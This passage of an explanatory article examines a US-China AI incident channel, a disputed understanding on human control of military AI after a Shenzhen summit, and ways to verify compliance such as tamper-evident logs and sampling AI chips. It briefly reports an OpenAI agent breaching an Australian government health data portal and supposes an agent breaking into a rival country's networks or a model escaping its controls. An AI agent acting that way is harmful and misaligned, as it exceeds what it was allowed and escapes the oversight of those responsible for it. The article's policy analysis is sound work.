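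Five days later, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Here "super intelligence" means AI in general. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, however, spoke about keeping AI under human control.

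### What the incident channel still lacks

The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not explain which incidents it would cover or what each side would tell the other. The 1971 agreement was much more specific, covering any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained event that might lead to a nuclear explosion, as well as signs of interference with missile warning systems.

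Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel between the two governments to work, each would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then need an agreed threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff to handle the messages. He thought a likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers. A similar incident had recently occurred in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

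Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and said that anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. A government might readily admit an accident but would have little reason to report its own deliberate attack. The channel therefore seems most useful for persuading a rival that an incident was accidental.

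Even a well-designed channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thought an AI channel could survive periods of tension if both sides protected the sensitive information passed through it. If a company's model escaped its controls, the company might have to reveal how the model did so, which its government might not want a rival to know.

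Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argued that China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to reach any agreement that would slow China down. The Cold War superpowers accepted limits on missiles after the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. If AI followed the same pattern, stronger limits would become easier to agree on once neither side expected to gain much from waiting, but three or four decades of missile diplomacy are weak evidence for that prediction.

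### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The next round of the dialogue was due by November. On 10 November, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The same day, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

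On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also reached an understanding on military AI. His remarks, quoted in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, contain at least two different rules. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

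The first rule would cover a drone choosing a single target, or even software that decides which lorry to repair. The second might allow an autonomous drone to kill a soldier, as long as a person had ordered the battle. "Involved" is also vague, because it covers both an officer who spends two seconds approving a list of 50 targets and one who switches the system on and leaves.

Xinhua's account, by contrast, attributes to Xi alone the view that both countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and it mentions no military decisions. Brevity alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the same account reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship. VOA found no mention of the military understanding in the written statements released after the talks.

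Xi may have agreed to the principle in conversation without wanting to bind the PLA in public, or Bessent may have described a general exchange as a firm agreement. Either way, the understanding has less official backing than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which appeared in both governments' accounts. If China confirmed the understanding, though, it would apply to far more military decisions.

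Trump's remarks that week were hard to reconcile. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his warning that regulation could harm innovation with Xi's call for human control. Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. His speech in Shenzhen attacked "globalist regulation", so he may accept national rules but oppose international ones, which would still leave little room for a treaty.

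The weakest form of the understanding would require little of either country. Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. The United States could proceed with its Autonomous Warfare Command, and China could keep developing its drone swarms.

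### What each side could check

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In the Cold War, satellites could count missile silos because they are large and stay in one place. From 1988, inspectors also visited missile sites under the treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. It is much harder to tell whether a human approved a drone strike, because the same drone can often strike with or without human approval and an engineer can change its software in minutes.

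The two governments could start by exchanging their written rules on who must approve an attack. They would at least learn whether they mean the same thing by "major". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that few concrete scenarios still exist for how an AI error could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese officers could work through some such scenarios together without revealing how their weapons operate.

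Tamper-evident records could provide stronger evidence. Each side would log who approved an action and send the other a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the log afterwards. After a disputed strike, the accused state could show its rival the relevant record, and the rival could check it against the fingerprint. But the accused state could refuse to share the record, or could have falsified it before sending the fingerprint, so this method would be better at resolving honest misunderstandings than at catching deliberate deception.

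Large training runs offer more to inspect, since a data centre's power supply gives a rough idea of how much computing it does. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check a sample of chips against those records. If 1% of a country's chips had taken part in a forbidden run and inspectors checked 300 at random, their chance of picking at least one of those chips would be

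1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

That result depends on the snapshots surviving and on inspectors having a complete list of the chips. A complete list would be hard to get. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times. Inspectors in China would not see the rented chips and probably would not see the smuggled ones. Both governments would also have to let foreigners examine hardware that holds some of their companies' most valuable secrets.

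The incident channel may be the easiest of these arrangements to test, because the victim of a cyberattack has its own evidence. If an American agent broke into a Chinese company's network, China could compare its own logs with what Washington reported and check whether the warning arrived before the press reported the break-in.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A joint text that defined "major military actions" and named the offices responsible for the incident channel would not need inspectors, but it would give each side commitments to hold the other to, which the Shenzhen understanding does not yet do.
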